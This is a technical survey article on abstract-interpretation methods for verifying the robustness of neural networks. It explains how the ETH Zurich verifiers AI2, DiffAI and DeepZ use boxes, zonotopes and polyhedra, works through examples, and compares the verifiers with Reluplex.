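# Abstract domains for neural network verification, from AI2 to DeepPoly

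## Proving robustness with shapes borrowed from program analysis

To verify a neural network is to try to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended on every input in a given set. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published three programs for doing this, AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly, between May 2018 and January 2019. All three use geometric shapes to enclose the values that a network's neurons can take, and pass those shapes through the network layer by layer. The technique comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to check ordinary software. The programs are mostly used to verify the local robustness of image classifiers, meaning that the network gives the same label to every input in a stated region around a given input.

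### Networks, attacks and the limits of testing

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a learned weight, sums the results and a learned constant (the bias), and then applies a fixed function, the activation. The most common activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, v), so positive numbers pass unchanged and negative ones become zero. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues give a small example in *AI2*, the first of the three ETH papers, with the input (2, 3, 1). A neuron with weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1 computes 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. A second neuron, with weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, computes −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

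A weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function, so a ReLU network alternates affine steps with ReLU steps. A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is one large affine step in which the same weights recur. Urban (2020), in *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, writes a small network as a program, with one assignment for each weighted sum and one conditional for each ReLU ("0 if the value is below 0, else the value"). The program has no loops and no memory to manage, but it has a great many conditionals.

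An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Gehr and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that an undefended network classifies as a 9 after the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, adjusts its pixels. Local robustness means that no such examples exist near a given image. Formally, a network N is robust on a region X of inputs if N(x) lies in C for every x in X, where C is the set of outputs that give the correct label L the highest score. X is usually an L∞ perturbation region of size ε, in which each pixel may change independently by at most ε.

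Testing cannot settle the question because the region contains too many images to check. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepPoly, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) count the images for MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel handwritten digits. If each pixel can take only two values, there are 2^784 images, or about 10^236. Gehr and colleagues consider a milder change that only brightens the 84 brightest pixels of an 8, which still gives more than 10^1154 images when each pixel is a 64-bit number. An attack algorithm searches the region more effectively than random sampling, and a single success refutes robustness. But if the attack fails, nearly all of the region remains unexamined.

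### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Given enough time, a sound and complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning an input in the region to which the network gives a different label. An incomplete verifier may also answer "unknown", even when the property is true.

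Complete verification scales poorly to large networks. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, note that robustness of ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with network size. The problem is hard because each ReLU is a conditional that can be on or off. A network with k ReLUs therefore has up to 2^k combinations, and a complete method must examine or exclude all of them. Gehr and colleagues tested Reluplex, the leading complete verifier of 2017, and found that it typically took a few minutes on networks of up to 600 neurons. On larger networks, it often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had already proved.

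AI2, DeepZ and DeepPoly are incomplete by design. They aim to be always sound, but they don't guarantee an answer, which makes them faster. The field's yearly competition penalizes wrong answers much more than missing ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points.

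Complete methods also use incomplete ones as components. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, computes bounds on the network's outputs with a fast method closely related to DeepPoly's. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again, a procedure known as branch and bound. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cases it has to examine.

### Abstract interpretation

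Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. A program may have infinitely many possible runs, so no tool can follow them one at a time. The Cousots proposed replacing the set of values that the variables can take at some point in the program with a larger set that has a short description, and computing with the descriptions. Patrick Cousot explains in his online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, that no automatic tool can decide every interesting property of every program, so every tool must run forever, miss an error or raise a false alarm on some programs. A sound abstract interpreter that always halts will therefore raise some false alarms. Verifiers for ReLU networks also allow false alarms, but for a more practical reason, since their problem is decidable but exact answers take too long to compute.

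The simpler sets come from an abstract domain, a family of shapes each of which has a finite description, such as all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Two functions connect shapes with sets of points. The abstraction function α takes a set of points and returns a shape that contains it. The concretization function γ goes the other way and returns all the points that a shape contains. For each step f of the computation, the designer also supplies an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes the shape enclosing the step's inputs and returns a shape for its outputs. The transformer is sound if, for every shape a in the domain,

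f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The left side is the set of exact results of applying f to every point of a. The right side is the set of all points in the shape that the transformer returns. This shape must contain every point that f can produce from a, though it may also contain others.

Soundness carries over from single steps to whole networks. If f1# and f2# are both sound, then f2(f1(γ(a))) lies inside f2(γ(f1#(a))), which in turn lies inside γ(f2#(f1#(a))). The designer therefore needs one sound rule for affine steps and one for each activation function, and can chain them to any depth. To prove robustness, the verifier encloses the region X in a shape, applies the chained transformer N#, and checks whether

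γ(N#(α(X))) ⊆ C.

If the final shape lies entirely inside C, so do the true outputs, because the shape contains them all. Passing the shape through the network once therefore covers every image in the region, including the 2^784 that are too many to test individually.

If part of the final shape lies outside C, the result is inconclusive. That part may contain a real output, in which case the network is not robust, or it may consist only of points that the enclosures added along the way. The shape alone does not show which is the case. Urban's slides call this outcome an "alarm", and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls it a "don't know" state. The practical usefulness of an incomplete verifier therefore depends on its precision, meaning how few impossible values its shapes include.

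### Three shapes around four points

Gehr and colleagues compare three classical domains on an example small enough to check by hand. The input set consists of four points in the plane, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The function is a single affine step that sets y1 = 2x1 − x2 and y2 = x2. The property to prove, y1 ≥ −2, is true because y1 equals −1, 1, −1 and 2 at the four points.

The box domain keeps one independent interval for each variable. The tightest box around the four points is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. To bound y1 from below, the transformer combines the smallest x1 with the largest x2 and gets 2·0 − 3 = −3, so the proof fails. The bound is this low because the box includes the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four points. Two separate intervals cannot express that x2 is never large when x1 is small.

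The zonotope domain can express it. It writes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1, and different variables may share the same symbol. For the four points Gehr and colleagues use

x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2,
x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3.

Because ε1 occurs in both lines, x1 and x2 tend to rise and fall together. The shape is a hexagon, the box with two opposite corners cut off, including (0, 3). Substituting the two lines into 2x1 − x2 gives y1 = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, where the centre is 0 and half of the contribution of ε1 has cancelled. The smallest possible value of y1 is −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, which is just enough.

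A convex polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy any finite number of linear inequalities, each of which can involve any of the variables. Four inequalities describe the smallest convex shape containing the four points. One of them, x2 ≤ 2x1 + 1, can be rewritten as 2x1 − x2 ≥ −1, so the polyhedron directly gives the exact lower bound on y1.

| Domain | Shape around the four points | Integer points inside | Range of y1 | y1 ≥ −2 |
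|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 | 9 | −3 to 3 | not proved |
| Zonotope | centre (1, 2), three noise symbols | 7 | −2 to 2 | proved |
| Polyhedron | x2 ≤ 2x1 + 1, x2 ≤ 4 − x1, x2 ≥ 1, x2 ≥ x1 | 5 | −1 to 2 | proved |

The precision a proof needs depends on the property. The zonotope would have failed too if the task had been to show y1 ≥ −1, which also holds for all four points.

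### Where the shapes lose precision

All of the excess in the zonotope and the polyhedron came from enclosing the four points, and the affine step added none. In general, affine steps are exact for both shapes. A zonotope is the set of all points Mε + b, where ε is the list of noise symbols, M is a matrix of coefficients and b is the centre. Applying the affine map Wx + c gives (WM)ε + (Wb + c), which is a zonotope over the same symbols with no extra points. A polyhedron also stays exact, because the equation y = Wx + c is a pair of linear inequalities that the verifier can add to its list.

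Boxes lose precision at affine steps, and their losses grow with depth. Urban's slides give an example of a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, in which every ReLU in the first two hidden layers receives only non-negative values and so changes nothing. One neuron in the next layer equals x1 + x2 − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, but layer-by-layer interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. All of this error comes from the affine steps, and a zonotope would have avoided it.

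All three domains can lose precision at a ReLU, depending on the interval [l, u] of inputs it may receive. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and a single linear formula describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. Its graph bends at zero, so any convex shape that contains the graph also contains points that are not on it.

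The 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues gives an example network with one stable and one unstable ReLU. The inputs are x1 between 0 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.7. The first neuron computes x1 + x2, which lies between 0.1 and 1.3, so its ReLU is stable. The second computes x1 − x2, which lies between −0.7 and 0.5, so its ReLU is unstable. The smallest convex shape containing the graph of the second ReLU is a triangle with corners (−0.7, 0), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). At input 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to about 0.29. The analysis passes these impossible values to later layers, which widens their intervals. A wider interval is more likely to straddle zero, so the verifier may treat a stable ReLU as unstable and lose precision there too.

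The same network shows that a robustness check can fail even when the network is robust. Let r1 and r2 be the outputs of the two ReLUs. The network's two scores are r1 + r2 + 0.5 and 2r1 − r2 − 1, and robustness requires the first to exceed the second. The box domain puts the first score between 0.6 and 2.3 and the second between −1.3 and 1.6. These intervals overlap, so the check fails. But the difference of the scores is 1.5 − r1 + 2r2, and the same box intervals for r1 and r2 show that it is at least 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2, so the network is robust. The first check failed because it bounded the scores separately, as though the first could take its lowest value while the second took its highest.

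Polyhedra are the most precise of the three domains, but they require too much computation to use everywhere. The number of inequalities needed to describe a polyhedron can grow exponentially during the analysis. The usual algorithms also convert between inequalities and corner points, and even a plain box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. Gehr and colleagues left polyhedra out of their reported results because a run took several days on their smallest networks, which had three layers of 20 neurons. Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2017), from the same laboratory, had recently sped up the domain for ordinary software by two to five orders of magnitude, as reported in *Fast polyhedra abstract domain*. Networks are harder to analyze because they have thousands of neurons and a conditional at nearly every one. The DeepPoly paper describes unrestricted polyhedra as practically infeasible at that size.

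Abstract domains differ in what they record about each neuron. Storing only a lower and an upper bound takes little computation but loses every relation between neurons, while an unrestricted list of inequalities preserves the relations but takes too much computation for any real network. AI2 uses existing domains, mainly zonotopes, and splits the shape in two at each unstable ReLU before joining the halves again. A few months later, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which keeps the zonotope but replaces the splitting with approximations made for each activation function. Instead of a zonotope, DeepPoly stores an interval for each neuron, together with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons.

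## AI2: existing domains applied to neural networks

Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Martin Vechev presented AI2 (Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2018. Vechev leads the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, and Chaudhuri worked on the project while visiting from Rice University. Earlier sound verifiers accepted only fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. AI2 also accepted convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

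The ETH Zurich lab had already spent several years making abstract domains faster for ordinary software. *Making Numerical Program Analysis Fast* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2015) sped up the octagon domain, which keeps inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c between pairs of variables. A program's variables tend to fall into groups with no inequalities linking them, so the analysis can treat each group separately. This and other optimizations made octagon computations up to 146 times faster. Singh and colleagues then applied the same idea to polyhedra, and some analyses finished in seconds where older code had run out of memory or hit a four-hour limit. *A practical construction for decomposing numerical abstract domains* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2017) extended decomposition to other domains, and its implementation ran about twice as fast as *ELINA*, the lab's library of optimized domains.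 Decomposition is less useful for neural networks, because each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every output of the previous layer, so the variables don't separate into groups.

AI2 uses existing abstract domains for single shapes. Gehr and colleagues wrote it in the D programming language and connected it to Apron, a popular library that includes boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra. Apron has no operations built for neural networks, but it can pass a shape through an affine step, cut it with an inequality and merge two shapes, because ordinary program analysis needs these operations for assignments and conditionals. Gehr and colleagues therefore expressed each type of network layer using only these operations.

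### Layers as conditional affine transformations

The rewritten layers are conditional affine transformations, or CAT functions. Any affine function Wx + b is a CAT function. So is a list of cases, each pairing a condition with a CAT function, that applies the function from the first case whose condition x satisfies. Chaining CAT functions gives another CAT function. The conditions may combine only comparisons of the forms xi ≥ xj, xi ≥ 0 and xi < 0.

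A layer of n ReLUs becomes a chain of n CAT functions, each of which changes a single entry of the vector x:

ReLUi(x) = x, if xi ≥ 0,
ReLUi(x) = Ii←0 · x, if xi < 0.

Here Ii←0 is the identity matrix with row i set to zero, so multiplying by it sets xi to 0 and leaves the other entries unchanged. A fully connected layer is one affine step followed by this chain.

A convolutional layer has the same form once the image is flattened into a single vector. Gehr and colleagues give an example with a 4×4 image and one 2×2 filter, with weights 1, 0, −1 and 2 and bias 1. The filter fits into nine positions, so the equivalent matrix has nine rows, one for each output, and sixteen columns, one for each pixel. The first row has the four weights in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, which correspond to the four pixels in the top left corner of the image. The second row has them in columns 2, 3, 6 and 7, and so on.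 All other entries are zero.

A max-pooling layer shrinks an image by dividing it into small rectangles and keeping only the largest value in each. AI2 first reorders the vector with an affine step so that the values of each rectangle are next to each other. It then applies one case function per rectangle, with a case for each possible position of the maximum. In a 2×2 rectangle with the values 0, 1, 2 and −4, the third value is the largest (x3 ≥ x1, x3 ≥ x2 and x3 ≥ x4), so the function applies a matrix that keeps the third entry and deletes the other three.

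### The ReLU rule

For affine steps, AI2 uses the affine operation of the domain the user has chosen. Case functions need two more operations. The *meet*, a ⊓ E, returns a shape containing every point of a that satisfies the condition E. The *join*, a1 ⊔ a2, returns a shape containing every point of a1 and every point of a2. The domain must also have an element ⊥ that represents the empty set.

For the i-th ReLU of a layer, the rule is

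ReLUi#(a) = (a ⊓ (xi ≥ 0)) ⊔ Ii←0 · (a ⊓ (xi < 0)).

AI2 cuts the shape a into a part where neuron i is non-negative and a part where it is negative. It leaves the non-negative part unchanged and sets neuron i to 0 in the negative part. It then joins the two results into one shape and repeats the procedure for neuron i + 1. If neuron i is never negative in the shape, the negative part is ⊥ and the join returns the other part. Max pooling works the same way, but with four parts for a 2×2 rectangle.

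The rule is sound for any domain whose meet, join and affine operations are sound, because these operations never drop a reachable value, though they may add unreachable ones. In a poster abstract for the same project, Gehr and colleagues point out that the meet and join of zonotopes are necessarily approximate. Cutting a zonotope or uniting two zonotopes usually produces a shape that is not a zonotope.

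Gehr and colleagues illustrate the rule with a one-layer network that computes 2x1 − x2 and x2 and applies a ReLU to each. The inputs are again the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and z0 is the zonotope that encloses them. The ranges below follow from the formulas in the paper.

| Shape | How AI2 obtains it | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| z0 | zonotope around the four points | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
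| z1 | affine step applied to z0 | −2 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| z2 | z1 cut with "first value ≥ 0" | −1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| z3 | z1 cut with "first value < 0" | −2 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| z4 | z2, unchanged | −1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| z5 | z3 with the first value set to 0 | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| z6 | join of z4 and z5 | −1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| z7 | ReLU rule for the second value | −1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |

The affine step gives

z1 = (0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3, 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3),

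with each noise symbol between −1 and 1. To cut this shape, AI2 narrows the interval of a noise symbol. It restricts ε2 to [0, 1] for z2 and to [−1, 0] for z3. No real point is lost, because every point of z1 with a non-negative first value can be written with some ε2 ≥ 0. But the narrowing also lets in points from the wrong side of the cut. Setting ε1 = −1, ε2 = 0 and ε3 = 1 gives the point (−1, 2), which is in z2 even though its first value is negative. An exact cut would be a pentagon. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot have five corners.

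The shape z3 has the same kind of error on the opposite side, since it includes (1, 2). This error does not affect the result, because setting the first value to 0 flattens all of z3 onto the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3), which already lies inside z4. The join therefore returns z4. In general, neither part contains the other, and the join adds points that are in neither. The second value is always at least 1, so its ReLU is stable and z7 equals z6.

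False points therefore enter this run at two places. The original enclosure z0 replaces four points with a whole hexagon, and the cut that produces z2 adds a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 2). This triangle makes up a quarter of the area of z7.

The property to prove is that the network always chooses label 2, which means y2 ≥ y1. AI2 checks this by intersecting z7 with the opposite condition, y2 < y1. The result is empty, so the proof succeeds. For a classifier with ten labels, AI2 makes nine such checks, one for each wrong label. In this example, AI2 cannot prove y1 ≥ 0 because z7 contains the point (−1, 2), even though y1 is the output of a ReLU and can never be negative. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) reuses the example to show how zonotopes can be used in a probabilistic version of the analysis.

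### Keeping several zonotopes

AI2 can avoid some joins by keeping the parts separate. In a powerset domain, the analysis tracks a set of shapes instead of one. The set represents every point that lies in at least one of the shapes, so a join just puts the shapes into the same set and adds no points. However, each unstable ReLU can double the number of shapes.

Gehr and colleagues therefore limit the set to N zonotopes. While there are more than N, AI2 repeatedly replaces the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres with their join. They call this domain ZonotopeN and report results for N from 2 to 64. A proof succeeds only if every remaining zonotope satisfies the property.

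Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network for which two zonotopes succeed and one fails. Its two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The hidden neurons compute x1 − 3x2 + 1, whose ReLU is unstable, and 3x2 + 1, whose ReLU is stable. With r1 and r2 for the ReLU outputs, the scores of the two classes are

A = r1 + 1.1r2 − 3,
B = −r1 + r2 + 1.2.

B always scores higher than A. The difference B − A is 4.2 − 2r1 − 0.1r2, and its smallest value is 0.1, at r1 = 2 and r2 = 1. But the joined zonotope also contains the point r1 = 2, r2 = 2, where both scores equal 1.2, so the proof fails. The network can never reach this point, because r1 + r2 equals x1 + 2 whenever the first ReLU is on, and x1 + 2 is at most 3.

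If the analysis keeps the two halves separate, neither contains an unsafe point and the proof succeeds. The failure comes from the zonotope join. B − A is linear, so if it is positive on both halves, it is also positive on their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them. The join of polyhedra is this hull, so a single polyhedron would have been enough. A zonotope must be symmetric, so the zonotope join here includes points outside the hull.

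### Results on image classifiers

Gehr and colleagues evaluated AI2 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, which ranged from 3 layers of 20 neurons each to 9 layers of 200. The convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

The perturbation was brightening. For an image x and a bound δ, each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may independently take any value from its current one up to 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, for example, pixels of 0.85 and 0.9 may each rise to any value up to 1, while a pixel of 0.6 stays fixed. Gehr and colleagues selected 10 images from each dataset and tried six bounds (0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085), which gave 60 properties per dataset.

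On the convolutional networks, AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes for MNIST and at most an hour for CIFAR. On both networks, it proved all ten properties at the smallest bound and at least one at the largest. On MNIST, zonotopes proved 80% of the properties at the bounds 0.025 and 0.045, while boxes proved none. The gap was smaller on CIFAR, where boxes and zonotopes proved the same properties at the two largest bounds.

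Zonotopes also proved more properties than boxes on the fully connected 9×200 networks. On MNIST, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On CIFAR, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. All runs finished within an hour, and verifying an MNIST property with plain zonotopes took less than 10 seconds on average. Larger sets of zonotopes took longer, but the running time grew only polynomially with N.

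The benefit of going from one zonotope to 64 is less clear. Gehr and colleagues write that Zonotope64 beat plain zonotopes on the MNIST 9×200 network at each of the four largest bounds, which would bring the total to at least 47. But in their comparison with Reluplex, they give 45 of 60 for what appears to be the same network. With either figure, most of the improvement over boxes came from switching to a single zonotope.

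These percentages are weak evidence of how robust the networks are in general. Each is based on ten images, so one image changes it by ten percentage points. Even if the images were a random sample, 8 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. The 60 properties are also not independent, because the region for a small bound lies inside the region for a larger one. The comparison between domains is more reliable, since every domain was tested on the same images and a gap as large as 11 against 43 is unlikely to be due to the choice of images.

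Brightening is also a mild perturbation. No pixel rises by more than δ, so the region lies inside the L∞ region of size δ. In the digit 8 example with δ = 0.085, only 84 of the 784 pixels may change. A photograph may have very few pixels near full brightness, and if it has none, the region contains only the original image and the proof is trivial. This may partly explain why boxes did better on CIFAR than on MNIST. AI2 can also handle L∞ regions, which a zonotope describes exactly, but Gehr and colleagues reported no results for them.

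### Comparison with Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduces a complete verifier of the same name that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them temporarily violate the relation output = max(0, input). It then repairs the violations one at a time. If the repairs do not settle a ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs.

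Reluplex did not support convolutional networks, so Gehr and colleagues compared it with AI2 on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour for each property. On networks of up to 600 neurons, the two systems proved roughly the same properties. AI2 was slightly ahead, but only because Reluplex crashed on some of them. On the larger networks, AI2 proved many more. Using the Zonotope64 domain, it proved 57 of the 60 properties on the 6×200 network and 45 on the 9×200 network, while Reluplex proved 3 and 0.

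The one-hour limit put Reluplex at a disadvantage, but a somewhat longer limit would probably not have changed the results much, because Reluplex often took more than a day when run without one. The networks were also up to six times as large as those Katz and colleagues had used.

Only Reluplex could also disprove properties, which a count of proofs leaves out. On the 9×200 network, it returned counterexamples to some of the properties, so no sound verifier could have proved all 60. Such tests can include many false properties. In a later set of 585 brightening properties on fully connected networks, Anderson and colleagues found counterexamples to 123.

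### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare methods of training networks to resist attacks. They trained the MNIST convolutional network in four ways and measured the size of the perturbations each version provably withstood along the direction used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Given a network and an image x, this attack computes a direction ρ in which an adversarial example is likely to lie and takes a step of size ε along it. AI2 had to verify the line of images x + ερ with ε between 0 and δ. For each of 20 random images, a binary search found the largest δ for which AI2 could verify this line using plain zonotopes.

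| Network | How the training differs | Average verified δ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no defence | 0.026 |
| GSS | adds a penalty based on FGSM | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | adds penalties based on attacks on other networks as well | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | trains on images altered by a multi-step version of FGSM | 0.209 |

The network trained with the MMSTV defence had the largest bound for all 20 images. Its average bound was about eight times that of the undefended network. The other two defences helped only slightly, which agreed with earlier evidence that such defences are too weak.

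The measured δ is a lower bound on how far the network is robust along the line. A larger value can mean that the network is more robust, or also that its ReLUs are more often stable and AI2 loses less precision. In the poster abstract, Gehr and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the defences differ in how amenable they make networks to verification with AI2. The proofs also cover only one line per image. They rule out a single FGSM step of any size up to δ, but an attacker who takes several steps can leave the line by changing direction.

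### Why the generic join was slow and imprecise

Much of AI2's running time and lost precision comes from its rule for ReLUs. The rule handles one neuron at a time, but each meet and join works on the whole shape. Cutting the shape at neuron i narrows noise symbols that also occur in the formulas of other neurons. The two halves can therefore differ in many neurons, and the join must find formulas that cover both versions of each. AI2 may have to repeat this for every unstable ReLU, and the 9×200 network has 1,800 neurons. Any false points that a join adds are carried to the next neuron, where they can make a stable ReLU look unstable.

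Keeping more zonotopes reduces the number of harmful joins but makes the analysis slower. Anderson, Chaudhuri and colleagues measured both effects on 602 brightening properties across seven networks. They had no access to the original program, so they reimplemented AI2 from the paper. They allowed 1,000 seconds of processor time for each property. Their own verifier, Charon, solved 84.7% more properties than plain zonotopes and 59.7% more than Zonotope64, so Zonotope64 solved about 16% more than plain zonotopes. But Zonotope64 timed out on every property of the convolutional network. This doesn't conflict with the results of Gehr and colleagues, who had reported convolutional results only for boxes and plain zonotopes.

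Charon gained its advantage partly by searching for counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do, and partly by splitting the input region whenever a proof failed. It still used AI2's rules to analyze each piece. The SRI Lab soon abandoned AI2's rule for ReLUs. In the DeepZ paper, Singh and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AI2, called the old rule "slow and imprecise" and blamed the zonotope join, which requires heavy computation. DeepZ changes only the formula of the neuron that passes through the ReLU, so it needs neither a meet nor a join. The lab's verifiers are now part of *ERAN*, a software package that replaces AI2, and its developers ask researchers to compare new methods with ERAN instead.

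## DeepZ: a zonotope rule made for each activation function

The SRI Lab first dropped AI2's split-and-join rule in DiffAI, a system for training networks so that a verifier can later prove them robust. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented DiffAI in July 2018, two months after AI2. Training this way requires analyzing a shape for each training image many times, and AI2's rule is much too slow for that. DeepZ followed in December 2018 with a more precise ReLU rule that also avoids splitting and joining, and with rules for two other activation functions.

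### DiffAI: training networks to be provable

Ordinary training runs images through the network, computes the loss on each, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. DiffAI runs the whole perturbation region around each image through the network as a shape, then uses the output shape to compute an upper bound on the loss for any image in the region. With boxes, for instance, it can compute the loss using the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest for every other label. The calculation consists of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so it has a gradient almost everywhere, and training can reduce the bound as it would an ordinary loss.

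DiffAI's ReLU rules work on one neuron at a time. Let x be the input of an unstable ReLU, with values between l and u, and let y be its output. The simplest rule discards the formula for x and keeps only the fact that y lies between 0 and u:

y = u/2 + (u/2)·ε_new,

where ε_new is a new noise symbol between −1 and 1. Another rule keeps the formula for x and adds an error. The ReLU raises its input by at most −l, so

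y = x − l/2 − (l/2)·ε_new.

Discarding x is better when u is small compared with −l, because y is then nearly always 0. Keeping x is better when −l is small compared with u, because the ReLU then rarely changes its input. DiffAI can choose between the two rules by comparing −l with u. Both rules change only the formula for y, so DiffAI needs no meet or join.

Each of these rules introduces a noise symbol, and a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs would soon have formulas with thousands of terms. DiffAI limits this growth with *hybrid zonotopes*, which give each neuron one private error term next to the shared ones:

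x_i = c_i + b_i·β_i + E_i1·ε1 + … + E_im·εm.

Only neuron i uses β_i, while all neurons share ε1 to εm. DiffAI adds the error from a ReLU to the private coefficient b_i, so the number of shared symbols stays at m throughout the network. An affine step with weights W and bias d turns the centres c into Wc + d, the shared coefficients E into WE, and the private coefficients b into |W|b, where |W| holds the absolute values of W's entries.

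The absolute values make the analysis less precise, because private errors can add up but never cancel. Suppose a neuron has a private error of 0.5 and two neurons in the next layer each copy its value. The difference between the copies is always 0, and a shared noise symbol would cancel to give exactly 0. The hybrid zonotope gives each copy its own private error of 0.5, so the analysis computes a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. A hybrid zonotope with no shared symbols is a box, and one with no private terms is an ordinary zonotope.

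Training can use a domain that needs less computation than the one used for the final proof, and even boxes turned out to be useful. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) presented a training method built at DeepMind from interval bounds alone. The ETH group extended DiffAI to larger networks, including the 34-layer ResNet-34 and the 100-layer DenseNet-100. To do this, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) added special layers that adjust the precision of the analysis partway through the network.

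DiffAI trains a network to improve the bound that an abstract domain can prove. A network can resist every known attack and still have a poor bound. The training pushes the weights towards values for which the shapes stay small. This makes the network both more robust and easier to verify, and the two effects are hard to separate in the results for DeepZ.

### The smallest parallelogram around a ReLU

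DeepZ keeps DiffAI's neuron-by-neuron approach but chooses the formula for y more carefully. In a rule that rewrites only y, the new formula has the form

y = λx + constant + error·ε_new.

In the xy-plane, this formula describes a parallelogram with two vertical sides, at x = l and x = u, and two sides of slope λ. The rule is sound if the parallelogram contains the graph of the ReLU over [l, u]. Many slopes allow this, and Singh and colleagues choose the one that gives the smallest area.

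The area depends on the gap between the ReLU and the line λx. For a slope between 0 and 1, the gap is 0 at x = 0 and grows in both directions, to −λl at the left end and (1 − λ)u at the right end. The lower side of the parallelogram therefore passes through the origin, and the upper side must lie above it by the larger of the two end gaps. Multiplying this height by the width u − l gives the area:

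A1(λ) = (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), if λ ≤ u/(u − l),
A2(λ) = λ·(−l)·(u − l), if λ ≥ u/(u − l).

As λ increases, A1 falls and A2 rises. Both are smallest at λ = u/(u − l), where the two end gaps are equal. The upper side then passes through both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the height is −ul/(u − l). Half of this height is the error term μ, which gives DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU:

y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

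For a stable ReLU, DeepZ sets y to x or to 0, which is exact and needs no new symbol. The two DiffAI rules above are the extreme cases λ = 0 and λ = 1. For l = −2 and u = 2, the shapes compare as follows.

| Shape | Formula for y | Area | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 (discard x) | 1 + ε_new | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| Slope 1 (keep x) | x + 1 + ε_new | 8 | −2 to 4 |
| DeepZ, slope ½ | 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5ε_new | 4 | −1 to 2 |
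| Triangle | three inequalities | 2 | 0 to 2 |

The triangle is the smallest convex shape around the graph, and it always has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. In the published reviews of the paper by Singh and colleagues, one reviewer asked why they had not used the triangle. A zonotope can't represent it, because zonotopes are symmetric about their centre. A verifier that used triangles would have to store inequalities and solve an optimization problem to find each neuron's bounds. In a zonotope, the bounds are just the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients.

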